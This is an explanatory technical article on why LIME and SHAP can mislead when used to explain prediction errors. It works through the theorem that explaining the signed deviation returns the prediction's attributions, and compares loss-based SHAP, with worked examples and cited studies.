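# Why LIME and SHAP can mislead when they are used to explain model errors

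## What LIME and SHAP compute, and what a model error is

Feature attribution explains a machine-learning model's output by giving each input a score. The score is that input's share in some quantity the analyst computes from the model, most often a single prediction. Suppose a bank's model puts a loan applicant's risk of default at 12 per cent, against an average of 8. The scores then show how many of the four extra points come from the applicant's income, how many from existing debts, and so on. The two best-known methods are LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), and SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017). Both treat the model as a black box, so the analyst must be able to run it on chosen inputs but need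 not look inside it.

Practitioners also use these methods when a prediction has gone wrong. *Black-Box Anomaly Attribution* (Idé and Abe, 2023) lists earlier studies that applied Shapley values, which SHAP is based on, to sensor faults, unexpected crop yields and unusual warranty claims. Practitioners hope that the input with the largest score caused the error, but whether it did depends on what the scores measure.

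### The error, and a small example

A model f takes the inputs x for one case and returns a prediction f(x), and y is the value observed later. The prediction error, or residual, is r = y − f(x). Some authors, including Idé and Abe, use the signed deviation f(x) − y, which has the opposite sign. A loss is a non-negative penalty for an error, such as the squared error (y − f(x))². For models that output probabilities, one such loss is the log loss, which grows as the probability assigned to the correct answer falls.

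All of these quantities depend on y, which is not an input of the model, so f(x) is the same whatever y turns out to be. A large residual can therefore mean that the model is poor, or that the model is fine and the observation is unusual.

Take a model with two inputs, f(x) = 2x₁ + x₂. In the data, the inputs are independent, both have mean 0, and their standard deviations are 2 and 3. For the recorded input (1, 3), the model predicts 2 × 1 + 3 = 5, but the observed value is 10. The residual is 5, the signed deviation is −5 and the squared error is 25. A bad sensor reading, an unusual event or a flaw in the model could each produce that gap, and nobody can tell which did from these numbers alone.

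### LIME

LIME replaces a complicated model with a simple linear one that imitates it near the case in question. The procedure runs as follows.

1. Take the case x and make many altered copies of it. For a text, LIME removes words at random; for an image, it greys out patches.
2. Run the model on every copy z and record the output f(z).
3. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from x. Ribeiro and colleagues use π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is a distance and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood.
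4. Fit a linear model g that makes the weighted sum of squared gaps, Σ π(z)(f(z) − g(z′))², as small as possible while using at most K inputs. Here z′ is a simplified description of the copy, such as a list of the words that remain. LIME picks the K inputs with the lasso, a form of regression that sets weak coefficients to exactly zero, and then estimates their coefficients by weighted least squares.
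5. Report the coefficients of g as the explanation.

If the analyst fits g directly to the input values, each coefficient is a slope that measures how fast the prediction changes near x as that input changes. Idé and Abe analyse this form of LIME and note that the scores become estimates of the model's partial derivatives at x as the penalty on coefficients shrinks towards zero. The model in the example is already linear, so the fit is exact and the slopes are 2 and 1, which ranks input 1 first. The recorded values 1 and 3 don't affect the scores, so any other case would get the same two.

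By default, the LIME software handles tables of numbers rather differently, as Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) explain in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*. It cuts each numerical input into four bins at the quartiles of the training data. To make a copy, it picks a bin at random for each input, separately from the other inputs, and draws a value inside that bin. Then it fits the linear model to ones and zeros that record whether each value landed in the same bin as the original. According to LIME's documentation, the software makes 5,000 copies by default and fits the final model with ridge regression (least squares with a mild penalty on large coefficients).

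With bins, the coefficient is no longer a slope. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), an earlier analysis of the same method, notes that binning breaks the obvious link with the gradient. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that, for a linear model, each score equals the model's own coefficient times a difference, the mean of the bin containing the case minus the average of the other bins' means. If the inputs in the example follow normal distributions, the value 1 falls in the third quartile of input 1 and the value 3 in the top quartile of input 2. The default scores are then roughly 1.8 and 5.5, which now puts input 2 well ahead.

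Binning also gives two cases in the same bins the same explanation, apart from sampling noise. When Garreau and von Luxburg switched from four bins to five for a linear model with ten inputs, all the scores for a case in the middle of the range dropped to nearly zero, because the central bin's mean equaled the average of the other bins' means. So readers need to know how LIME was set up before they ask what a published score has to do with an error.

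### SHAP

SHAP uses a rule that Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. The players are the model's inputs, and a coalition S is a set of inputs whose recorded values are treated as known. The coalition's value, v(S), is the model's expected output when only those values are known. It equals the average prediction when no inputs are known and f(x) when all of them are.

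When input i joins a coalition S, the expected output changes by v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). That change usually depends on which inputs were already there, so the Shapley value averages it over all the coalitions that i could join. With d inputs in total, the score is

φᵢ = Σ over S without i of [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, explain the factor in front by imagining that the inputs are revealed one at a time in random order. The factor is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i, and the score is the average change when i appears. The scores always sum to f(x) minus the average prediction. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy, and they show that Shapley values are the only additive scores that also meet two further conditions: a missing input gets zero, and an input's score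 never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes more.

The example has four coalitions. With no input known, the expected output is 0. With input 1 known it is 2, with input 2 known it is 3, and with both known it is 5. Input 1 adds 2 whether it comes first or second, and input 2 adds 3 either way, so the SHAP scores are (2, 3). Lundberg and Lee show that, in general, for a linear model with independent inputs, an input's score is its coefficient times the quantity (its value minus its mean).

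| Score | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, fitted to the input values | 2 | 1 |
| LIME, default quartile bins | about 1.8 | about 5.5 |
| SHAP | 2 | 3 |

The slopes rank input 1 first and SHAP ranks input 2 first, for the same case and the same simple model. Both calculations are correct. A slope measures how much a small change in the input would change the prediction. A SHAP score measures how much of the difference between this prediction and the average prediction is attributed to the input's value. A maintenance engineer who first checked the input with the largest score would go to different instruments depending on the method. The SHAP scores sum to 5 and the residual is also 5, but this is a coincidence. SHAP divides up the prediction minus the average prediction, which would still be 5 if the observed value had been 5 and the model had made no error.

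The number of coalitions doubles with every extra input, and Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact calculation at about twenty inputs. Beyond that, analysts use approximations such as Kernel SHAP, which samples coalitions and estimates all the scores at once with a weighted regression much like LIME's. Its weights make the estimates converge on the Shapley values. For models built from decision trees, TreeSHAP uses the structure of the trees to compute exact scores quickly.

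Integrated gradients is a related method for differentiable models. It multiplies each input's difference from a chosen baseline value by the model's average slope with respect to that input along the straight line from the baseline to x. The scores sum to f(x) minus the prediction at the baseline.

### What it means for an input to be unknown

The definition of v(S) does not specify where the values of the unknown inputs come from. The software draws them from a background distribution. Marginal averaging fixes the inputs in S at their recorded values and draws the rest from the background data, ignoring whether they are compatible with the fixed values. Conditional averaging draws the rest only from cases that are compatible. In a model of house prices with the number of rooms fixed at nine, marginal averaging can pair nine rooms with the floor area of a studio flat, while conditional averaging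 uses only the floor areas of nine-room houses.

The two procedures agree when the inputs are independent, as in the running example, but otherwise they can disagree even about whether an input matters. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives a case with two inputs that are each 0 or 1 and are always equal, and a model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ that ignores the second input. When both inputs are 1, the prediction is 1, which is 0.5 above the average prediction. Marginal averaging gives all of that difference to input 1, for scores of (0.5, 0). Conditional averaging also gives credit to input 2, because knowing input 2 reveals input 1, and the scores are (0.25, 0.25).

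Janzing and colleagues conclude that marginal averaging is right in principle, although Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with conditional averages and used marginal ones only as an approximation that assumes independent inputs. The main objection to marginal averaging is that it runs the model on inputs that could never occur, such as (1, 0) in the case above, where nothing in the training data constrains the model's output. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) raises this problem, but the analysts in that study rated as clearest a variant of SHAP that makes it worse by drawing every unknown input separately. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) uses the usual labels for the two positions, calling marginal scores "true to the model" because they credit only inputs that the model uses, and conditional scores "true to the data" because they account for correlations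 among inputs.

Recent papers still disagree about whether to use the conditional or the marginal version. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) treats the conditional version as standard but acknowledges that the conditional distributions are typically unknown and have to be estimated. Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, also prefers the conditional version for some purposes, but reports that recent releases of widely used software default to the marginal one and that the choice "is not a settled matter". Sarpong and Commey consider marginal scores the natural choice for debugging a model. That seems reasonable up to a point, since an input that the model ignores gets a marginal score of zero.

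Inputs are often correlated, and even weak correlation can make the rankings from LIME and SHAP less accurate. In *Explainability in machine learning*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Cickovic and Serafino generated artificial data with 50 inputs from a known linear equation and trained four kinds of model on them. They then checked whether LIME, SHAP and two other methods ranked the inputs in the order of the true coefficients, and repeated the test 500 times. With independent inputs, the agreement was close to perfect. With correlated inputs, at a median absolute correlation of only about 0.20, the typical rank agreement fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and in some runs it was negative. The test doesn't separate errors in the explanations from errors in the models, because a model trained on correlated data may itself give weight to the wrong inputs, and an accurate account of that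 model would then score badly too. In either case, the ranking is wrong for someone who wants to learn about the world from the scores.

### Causes inside the model and causes in the world

The word "cause" has a precise meaning in this field. A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables that it directly affects. A structural causal model adds an equation for every variable, which computes it from its direct causes and a noise term of its own. The noise term stands for whatever the direct causes do not determine. Imagine a cooling system in which the position of a valve sets the flow of coolant, and the flow sets the temperature of a machine:

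flow = valve position + noise
temperature = 80 − 3 × flow + noise

An intervention sets a variable to a value from outside the system. To work out the effect of setting the flow to 4, written do(flow = 4), the analyst replaces the equation for flow with flow = 4 and leaves the equation for temperature unchanged. Observing a flow of 4 is evidence about the valve's position, but setting the flow to 4 is not, because the intervention leaves the valve where it was.

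Janzing and colleagues use this vocabulary to defend marginal averaging. Setting some of the model's inputs by hand while the rest vary as they normally do is an intervention, and the marginal average is the model's expected output under that intervention. But they stress that they mean causes of the model's output. They distinguish an object's real attributes from the numbers fed into the algorithm, and their argument relies only on the causal links from those numbers to the output. It doesn't depend on how the real attributes affect one another, and it doesn't show how they do.

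Suppose a valve sticks, the flow drops, the machine heats up, and a model that reads only the temperature makes a bad prediction. The valve is the root cause, the variable where the disturbance entered the system. The temperature is the proximate cause, the variable that directly led to the model's error. LIME and SHAP can score the temperature but not the valve, because the valve is not an input to the model. Sarpong and Commey warn that even when a model reads every variable in the system, most attributions measure association relative to some reference distribution, and become causal only under assumptions that studies rarely state.

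### Four ways to apply attribution to an error

"Explaining an error with SHAP" can mean any of four analyses, each of which divides a different quantity among the inputs.

The most common practice is to pick a case that the model got wrong and explain the prediction f(x) as usual. Results have been mixed. In *Red Teaming Models for Hyperspectral Image Analysis Using Explainable AI* (2024), researchers computed SHAP scores for models that estimate soil properties from images. They compared large overestimates, large underestimates and the best predictions, and found the same set of features in each group, in varying order, so it was hard to tell which features were responsible for the errors. *Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models* (2022) reports that in preliminary experiments with LIME, the top features were similar whether or not the error was large.

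*Secondary control activation analysed and predicted with explainable AI* (2021) reports that SHAP traced a day-ahead model's mispredictions of how much reserve power the grid would call on to large errors in the forecast of solar generation. But the SHAP scores came from an extended model that took those forecast errors as an input. On the day in question, that input had a large SHAP score and the extended model predicted better than the day-ahead model, so the researchers inferred that the day-ahead model had lacked this information. The inference is sensible, but it depends on comparing two models and on the researchers having thought of the right cause beforehand and measured it.

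Running LIME or SHAP on the signed deviation, f(x) − y, is a more direct way to explain an error than running it on f(x), but Idé and Abe prove that it leaves the scores unchanged. For LIME, they describe sampling about a thousand points near the case, subtracting the observed y from the prediction at each point, and fitting the linear model to the differences.

Analysts can also explain the loss, giving an input credit if knowing its value brings the prediction closer to y and blame if it moves the prediction further away. SAGE, a relative of SHAP that Sarpong and Commey describe, does this for a whole data set. It defines the value of a coalition of inputs as the negative of the average loss when only those inputs are known, so the scores show how much each input contributes to the model's overall accuracy. The label "loss-based" can mislead, because Gnasso's version of SAGE measures squared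 distance from the model's own full prediction instead of from y. It therefore divides up the variance of the predictions and contains no information about errors.

Finally, an analyst can train a second model to predict the first one's errors from the same inputs, and explain that model. Residual models are also used to improve accuracy. *Deep Residual Error and Bag-of-Tricks Learning for Gravitational Wave Surrogate Modeling* (2022) trains a second neural network on the residuals of a first and adds its output as a correction, which improved accuracy more than anything else the paper tried. *Explainable AI by BAPC* (2021) uses such a correction for explanation, without LIME or SHAP. It trains a random forest or a neural network on the residuals of a simple base model, subtracts the predicted residuals from the data, fits the base model again, and uses the change in the base model's parameters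 as the explanation. An analyst could instead run SHAP on the second model, but the scores can then reflect only the part of the error that is predictable from the inputs.

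## Why explaining the signed error gives back the explanation of the prediction

To explain the signed error, an analyst passes F(x, y) = f(x) − y to LIME or SHAP in place of f and interprets each score as an input's contribution to the error. Idé, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2021) did this with both methods in *Anomaly Attribution with Likelihood Compensation* to get a baseline for their own method. They noted that the scores do not depend on y but gave no proof. Idé and Abe (2023) proved this in *Generative Perturbation Analysis for Probabilistic Black-Box Anomaly Attribution* and named the property.

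They call an attribution method deviation-agnostic if, for every regression model f, every case (x, y), every input i and every number Δ,

Aᵢ(x, y) = Aᵢ(x, y + Δ),

where Aᵢ is the score of input i. Since Δ can be any number, it can be the one that makes the error vanish. A deviation-agnostic method therefore gives a badly wrong prediction the same scores as a perfect prediction from the same inputs.

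### The proofs

When LIME fits its linear model to F at N altered copies z of the case, with slopes β, an intercept β₀ and a penalty of strength ν, it minimises

(1/N) Σ [f(z) − y − β₀ − β·z]² + ν Σ |βᵢ|.

The observed value y is the same for every copy, so the intercept can absorb it. Writing b for y + β₀ turns the expression into the one that LIME minimises when it explains f, with b as the intercept. The penalty applies only to the slopes, so the shift doesn't change it, and the same slopes fit best in both problems. Idé and Abe add that the best slopes are unique because the problem is convex. Convexity alone doesn't guarantee uniqueness, but the argument doesn't need it, since both problems have the same set of best slopes. The same substitution works with distance weights, quartile bins and a ridge penalty, provided the penalty doesn't apply to the intercept.

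In the running example, the model is f(x) = 2x₁ + x₂, the recorded input is (1, 3), and the observed value is 10. LIME fits F(z) = 2z₁ + z₂ − 10 exactly, with slopes 2 and 1 and an intercept of −10. If the observed value had equaled the model's prediction of 5, the slopes would be the same and the intercept would be −5.

For SHAP, let v(S) again be the expected output of f when the analyst knows only the inputs in S. Subtracting a fixed y lowers that expectation by y for every coalition. When input i joins, the change is

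[v(S ∪ {i}) − y] − [v(S) − y] = v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S),

so y cancels before SHAP averages over the coalitions. In the example, the four coalition values were 0, 2, 3 and 5, and they become −10, −8, −7 and −5. Input 1 still adds 2 and input 2 still adds 3.

Shapley's axioms lead to the same result more quickly. Shapley values are additive, so the scores for f − y are the scores for f plus the scores for the constant −y. An input that never changes a coalition's value gets a score of zero, which *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) lists as the dummy or null-player property. No input can change a constant, so every score for −y is zero and the scores for f − y equal the scores for f.

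For F, the integrated-gradients score of an input with baseline value xᵢ⁰ is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ⁰) ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂xᵢ) dα.

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the case. Because y is a separate variable, ∂F/∂xᵢ equals ∂f/∂xᵢ everywhere on the line, so the score is the same as for f. Idé and Abe also move y from its own baseline to the observed value as the inputs move, but this doesn't change the score.

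The observed value ends up in LIME's intercept and in SHAP's base value, the average from which the scores start counting. Neither belongs to an input. For SHAP, the bookkeeping looks like this:

f(x) − y = [f(x) − average prediction] + [average prediction − y].

SHAP divides the first bracket among the inputs and does not assign the second to any of them. In the example, the deviation is −5 = 5 + (−10), so an analyst who asks SHAP to explain it gets scores that add up to +5.

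### How the three methods are related

Since all three methods turned out to be deviation-agnostic, Idé and Abe suspected a common structure. The link they found runs through expected integrated gradients, which averages the integrated-gradients score over baselines drawn from the data, so that nobody has to choose one. Let Δᵢ = xᵢ − xᵢ⁰, and let angle brackets stand for the average over baselines. A Taylor expansion of the expected integrated gradient around x begins with

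⟨Δᵢ⟩ ∂f/∂xᵢ − ½ Σₖ ⟨ΔᵢΔₖ⟩ ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xₖ.

In *Black-Box Anomaly Attribution*, Idé and Abe prove that the expansion of the SHAP score begins with the same two terms. In SHAP, the factor of ½ comes from the random order in which inputs join a coalition. When input i joins, its interaction with another input k contributes to the change only if k is still unknown, which happens half the time. The expected integrated gradients also have exactly the same sum as the SHAP scores.

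SHAP and integrated gradients therefore agree exactly for linear and quadratic models, but they can differ for others. For example, they differ for f(x) = x₁²x₂ at the case (1, 1) with the single baseline (0, 0). Changing either input alone from the baseline leaves the output at 0, so SHAP splits the output of 1 equally between the inputs. Integrated gradients gives 2/3 to input 1 and 1/3 to input 2.

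The agreement also depends on how SHAP fills in the unknown inputs. Idé and Abe call their version the conditional-expectation Shapley value, but the formula in *Black-Box Anomaly Attribution* uses marginal averaging. With conditional averaging, the agreement can fail even for a linear model. In Janzing and colleagues' example with two inputs that are always equal, expected integrated gradients matches the marginal SHAP scores but not the conditional ones. y cancels under either kind of averaging, as long as the analyst conditions only on the known inputs.

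Integrated gradients is linked to LIME in the limit as the baseline approaches the case. The integrated-gradients score shrinks to zero because the distance between the baseline and the case does, but the score's derivative with respect to xᵢ tends to ∂f/∂xᵢ, the slope that LIME estimates when there is no penalty.

None of the proofs depends on these relations, and agreement to second order could not transfer the property from one method to another. The relations also do not make the methods interchangeable in practice. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) kept the prediction model fixed and compared explanations for raw and binned versions of a continuous input. Binning changed the score for age by more than the explainer's own sampling noise in all six test conditions for Kernel SHAP, but in only two for LIME when measured on the raw scale. One difference is that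 LIME draws its altered copies in the raw coordinates, so the two explainers do not solve the same problem after binning.

### A test with two opposite errors

Idé and Abe tested the methods on f(x) = 2 cos(πx₁) cos(πx₂), a surface of regular hills and hollows. *Black-Box Anomaly Attribution* gives the second factor as sin(πx₂), but this looks like a misprint. A sine would make the surface flat along the line x₂ = 0, where the test takes place, and the paper's plot and discussion fit the cosine in *Generative Perturbation Analysis*.

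Both test points have the input (0.5, 0), where the model predicts 0. The observed value is +1 at point A and −1 at point B, so the model is too low at A and too high at B by the same amount. For the methods that need background data, Idé and Abe drew ten samples of 100 points from a uniform distribution over the square from −4 to 4 and scored both points with each sample.

LIME, SHAP and both forms of integrated gradients gave A and B identical scores when applied to f(x) − y. The z-score, an input's distance from its mean in standard deviations, did too, because its formula contains neither the model nor y. In *Generative Perturbation Analysis*, Idé and Abe add a point C with an observed value of 0, where the model makes no error, and work out exact scores for most of the methods. The table applies to all three points.

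| Method | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, no penalty | −2π (about −6.3) | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | −2 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 1) | −2/3 | 8/3 |
| SHAP | 0 | 0 |
| Z-score | about 0.2 | 0 |

The SHAP scores are zero because the prediction equals the average prediction and knowing only one input doesn't change the expected output. Elsewhere on this surface, SHAP splits the prediction equally between the two inputs, so it can never single one out.

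Idé and Abe regard A and B as outliers caused by a shift in x₁. The data can't establish that, since a faulty reading of y would look the same. But a misreading of x₁ alone could produce either error, while a misreading of x₂ alone could produce neither, because the model predicts 0 at x₁ = 0.5 whatever x₂ is. If x₁ is the right input to blame, LIME did rather well. Idé (2023), in *Explaining Anomalies of Black-Box Regression Function*, says that both LIME and integrated gradients identify x₁. Integrated gradients does so with the baseline (0, 0), but with (0, 1) it gives input 2 a score four times as large as input 1's.

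LIME's success is also limited. It gives x₁ the same score at C, where there is nothing to explain, and the same sign at A and B, where x₁ would have to be off in opposite directions. Only likelihood compensation, the method Idé and Abe propose, distinguishes A from B.

Idé and colleagues got the same result with another function, shaped like a Mexican hat. They tested the input (1, 0) with one observed value above the prediction (0.2) and one below it (0). LIME's score for x₁ was −0.29 in both cases, and SHAP did not distinguish the two cases either.

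This matters when someone reads the sign of a score. Idé and Abe trained a neural network to predict the progression of diabetes from ten measurements and explained the most anomalous case, a patient whose disease had progressed unusually little. LIME gave body-mass index a positive score because the model's slope was positive at that patient's measurements, and SHAP did so because the prediction was above average. A patient with the same measurements and unusually fast progression would have received the same scores.

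The theorem compares different observed values at the same inputs. Two cases with different inputs can get different scores, and those scores may happen to vary with the size of the error. The theorem therefore doesn't fully explain why LIME picked similar features for large and ordinary errors in the retail experiments. It also doesn't fully explain why Idé and colleagues found that LIME's scores showed little beyond a weekly pattern in a month of hourly energy data from an office building in India, even on days with obvious anomalies.

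### What the theorem assumes

The proofs require the observed value y to stay fixed while the explainer varies the inputs, and to enter the explained quantity as a separate term. Idé and Abe point out that F is linear in y, but linearity is neither sufficient nor necessary for y to cancel. The product x₁y is also linear in y, but y would remain in the scores. Adding any function of y to f(x), even a nonlinear one, would leave the scores unchanged.

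Simple variants of the signed deviation have the same problem. Explaining the residual, y − f(x), reverses the sign of every score. Explaining the relative error, (f(x) − y)/y, divides every SHAP score by y, which doesn't change their ranking by magnitude. Squared error is different because expanding (f(x) − y)² produces the term −2y·f(x), in which y multiplies the prediction and so affects what each input contributes. The theorem doesn't cover nonlinear losses of this kind.

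An analyst could also stop holding y fixed. To see what happens, suppose that the inputs in the running example follow normal distributions and that the observed value is the model's prediction plus independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 5. No model could then predict better from these inputs. These are the SHAP scores for f(x) − y at the input (1, 3) with an observed value of 10:

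| Treatment of y | Input 1 | Input 2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, as in the theorem | 2 | 3 | no score |
| A player, marginal averaging | 2 | 3 | −10 |
| A player, conditional averaging | −0.4 | 0.4 | −5.0 |
| Fixed, and used as evidence about unknown inputs | −0.8 | 0.8 | no score |
| Averaged over, given the known inputs | 0 | 0 | no score |

When y is a player, the explainer sometimes treats it as unknown. With marginal averaging, y's score is its mean minus its observed value, which is −10, and the inputs keep the scores they had. The three scores sum to the signed deviation of −5, but only because y's score makes up the difference. With conditional averaging, the inputs' scores change, but y still receives nearly all of the total. The analyst learns that the observed value was unusually high for these inputs, which was already clear from the error.

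Using y as evidence about the unknown inputs has a larger effect. An observed value of 10 suggests that input 1 was about 1.6 and input 2 about 1.8. Their recorded values are 1 and 3, so input 1 gets a negative score and input 2 a positive one. If the observed value had been 0, the scores would have been about 2.3 and 2.7, so this version is not deviation-agnostic. Idé and Abe's proof excludes it by assuming that the expected value of f depends only on the known inputs. This version also requires the analyst to estimate a joint distribution of inputs and outcomes.

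Averaging over y removes the case's own observed value. If the explainer draws y to match the known inputs, a coalition's value is the average error among cases that share those inputs. That average is zero here because the model has no systematic error. For a flawed model, the scores would show which inputs are associated with systematic errors, but cases with the same inputs would get the same scores even if their outcomes differed. If the explainer draws y without regard to the inputs, the mean of y is another constant and the scores return to 2 and 3.

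### Whether an unchanged score is a wrong score

A defender of SHAP can reply that the scores should stay the same when y changes, because they explain what the model did and changing y does not change the model. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) likewise defines the task as explaining the difference between one prediction and the average prediction. Sarpong and Commey blame failures of attribution in general on asking a method "a question it was not designed to answer". Idé and Abe partly agree. In their slides for *Generative Perturbation Analysis*, they call this insensitivity to y "obvious from the original definition", but they also present it as "a strong impossibility result".

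The reply is correct about explanations of f. An analyst who wants to know which inputs pushed the prediction up or down gets a proper answer, and that answer should not depend on the later outcome y. But an analyst who runs SHAP on f(x) − y is asking about the signed error, and the ranking of the inputs doesn't show that the answer is still about the prediction.

The theorem rules out only one choice of game, the signed deviation with y held fixed, and not Shapley values in general. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) points out that a machine-learning model is not itself a cooperative game, so someone has to define one, and that the game can represent either the prediction or the loss. *You Mostly Walk Alone* (2021), a study of trajectory prediction, treats the choice between explaining a prediction, its uncertainty or the model's performance as a design decision,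 and chooses performance.

Explaining the prediction also explains the error when the observed value equals the average prediction. In the running example, the average prediction is 0 and the SHAP scores are 2 and 3. If the observed value is also 0, the signed deviation is 5, which is the sum of the scores. The model has made an extreme prediction for an ordinary outcome, and it is reasonable to ask which inputs made the prediction extreme.

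When the prediction is ordinary and the outcome is extreme, SHAP has little or nothing to divide among the inputs. If the recorded input had been (0, 0) and the observed value 10, the model would have predicted 0 and missed by 10, but both inputs would have received SHAP scores of 0. Idé and Abe found a milder case in Boston house-price data. For one of the two worst outliers, integrated gradients gave a large score to the average number of rooms, but the SHAP score was close to zero because the district was near the average on that input. When they repeated the calculation with ten background samples of 100 districts each, the standard deviation of the SHAP score for rooms was larger than the score itself.

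## Explaining the loss, or a second model that predicts the error

The squared error differs from the signed deviation because it contains y multiplied by the prediction. Since Shapley values are additive, the SHAP score for (y − f(x))² is the score for f² minus 2y times the score for f, for any model. Changing y therefore changes an input's score, unless that input's score for the prediction is zero. Explaining the loss gives an answer that depends on the outcome, but it may still not identify the fault.

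### LIME and the slope of the loss

Without a penalty, and in a small enough neighbourhood, LIME's scores are slopes. The slope of the squared error with respect to input i is

−2(y − f(x)) · ∂f/∂xᵢ.

The factor in front is the same for every input, so LIME ranks the inputs by magnitude in the same order as when it explains the prediction. In the running example, where the observed value is 10 and the residual is 5, the slopes are −20 and −10 instead of 2 and 1. The log loss, or any other smooth loss computed from a single prediction, has a different common factor but gives the same ranking.

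The sign of the common factor still shows which way to move an input to reduce the loss. On Idé and Abe's cosine surface, the loss slope for x₁ is 4π at point A, −4π at point B and 0 at point C, where the model makes no error. LIME did not distinguish these points when it was used to explain the signed deviation. The common-factor result does not apply to LIME's default quartile bins, because they do not produce slopes. A lasso penalty also complicates the result, because a larger error scales up the slopes but not the penalty, so more inputs keep nonzero slopes.

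A steep slope shows that changing an input would reduce the error, but changing the model might reduce it too. Weather forecasters face this problem when they try to separate errors in the estimated starting state of the atmosphere from errors in the forecast model. *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026) optimises corrections to the starting state and the model's weights together, and examines how the error can be divided between them. In a proof-of-concept experiment, it uses a second, independent forecast model, Pangu-Weather, to guide the search towards changes in the starting state that improve both models' forecasts.

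### SHAP and the squared error

For a linear model with independent inputs, the SHAP scores for the squared error have a short formula. Let wᵢ be the coefficient of input i, sᵢ its standard deviation, and aᵢ its SHAP score for the prediction. Let r be the actual error and r₀ the error that the average prediction would have made. Once the inputs in S are known, the expected squared error is

v(S) = (r₀ − Σ aⱼ over j in S)² + Σ wⱼ²sⱼ² over j not in S.

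The first term is the gap that remains after the known inputs have moved the prediction, and the second is the spread due to the inputs that are still unknown. When input i joins S, the expected squared error changes by

−2aᵢ(r₀ − Σ aⱼ over j in S) + aᵢ² − wᵢ²sᵢ².

SHAP averages this over random orders, in which each of the other inputs comes before i half the time. All the scores aⱼ together sum to r₀ − r, so the sum over S averages (r₀ − r − aᵢ)/2. Substituting this gives

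φᵢ = −aᵢ(r₀ + r) − wᵢ²sᵢ².

In the running example, the average prediction is 0, so r₀ = 10 and r = 5. The scores for the prediction are 2 and 3, and wᵢ²sᵢ² is 16 for input 1 and 9 for input 2. The loss scores are −2 × 15 − 16 = −46 and −3 × 15 − 9 = −54. They sum to −100, which is the actual squared error of 25 minus the expected squared error of 125 when neither input is known.

Both scores are negative, so SHAP credits both inputs with lowering the loss. Suppose a faulty sensor recorded input 1 as 1 when it was really 3.5. The correct value would have given a prediction of exactly 10, so the fault caused the whole error, yet input 1 still scores −46. This happens because SHAP compares the recorded value with the values in the background data, not with the true value, and a reading of 1 brings the prediction closer to 10 than a typical reading does.

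r₀ + r is twice the distance from the midpoint of the average and actual predictions to the observed value. If the observed value lies above that midpoint, inputs that raised the prediction get credit. A bad reading does get blame if it pushes the prediction far enough the wrong way. For example, if the sensor had recorded input 1 as −4 instead of its true value of 1, and the observed value had been 5, the loss scores would have been 104 for input 1 and −54 for input 2.

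The formula assumes that SHAP computes the loss for each background case and then averages. An analyst can also average the predictions first and compute the loss of that average. The spread then never enters the loss, the last term disappears, and the score is simply −aᵢ(r₀ + r). The two conventions give these scores for inputs 1 and 2 at the recorded input (1, 3):

| Observed value | Squared error | Average of the losses | Loss of the average prediction |
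|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25 | −46, −54 | −30, −45 |
| 5 | 0 | −26, −24 | −10, −15 |
| 0 | 25 | −6, 6 | 10, 15 |

When the observed value is 0, the average prediction would have been perfect, and both inputs moved the model away from it. Under the first convention, input 1 still gets credit, because learning its value removes more spread than the move adds in error. Under the second, both inputs get blame. This convention's scores are always the prediction's own SHAP scores times a common factor, so the analyst would have had the same ranking without looking at the error.

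The formula also holds for curved models if each input contributes separately to the prediction, with the variance of that contribution replacing wᵢ²sᵢ². It does not hold for models with interactions. On the cosine surface, where the two inputs multiply each other, the loss scores at A and B are −1.5 for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂. Fixing x₁ at 0.5 holds the prediction at 0, while fixing x₂ at 0 lets it vary between −2 and 2. As a result, x₁ gets credit and x₂ gets blame, even though x₁ is the only input whose misreading alone could explain the errors. Point C gets the same scores because the scores for the prediction are zero there, so y drops out again.

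The formula also fails when inputs are dependent. With marginal averaging, the last term for a linear model then includes the covariances between inputs. Conditional averaging can again assign a share to an input the model ignores.

### Loss scores on real data

The tree version of SHAP can explain a model's loss. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) describe this option in *Explainable AI for Trees*, where they also monitor a model deployed in a hospital. A later method, DeepSHAP, handles neural networks, trees and linear models joined in a series. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2021) explains the loss by treating it as the final model in the series.

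DeepSHAP compares the explained case with one background case at a time. It calculates each input's contribution to the change in the prediction, multiplies these contributions by the ratio of the change in loss to the change in prediction, and averages the results over the background cases. For a model with a single output, the ratio is the same for every input. With squared error it is −(r_b + r), where r_b is the error from using the background case's prediction for the explained case. Averaging over the background data gives the formula above when the model is linear and its inputs are independent.

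Chen and colleagues tested the method on a model that predicts mortality using data from NHANES, a US health survey. They trained it on data from 1999 to 2008 and tested it on data from 2009 to 2014. To simulate a data error, they converted body weight from kilograms to pounds in the last two rounds of the survey. The ordinary SHAP scores for weight kept much the same overall shape as in training, and they note that the change would have been hard to see without colouring the points by survey round. Among people who died, the loss scores clearly showed that the inflated weights were causing many misclassifications.

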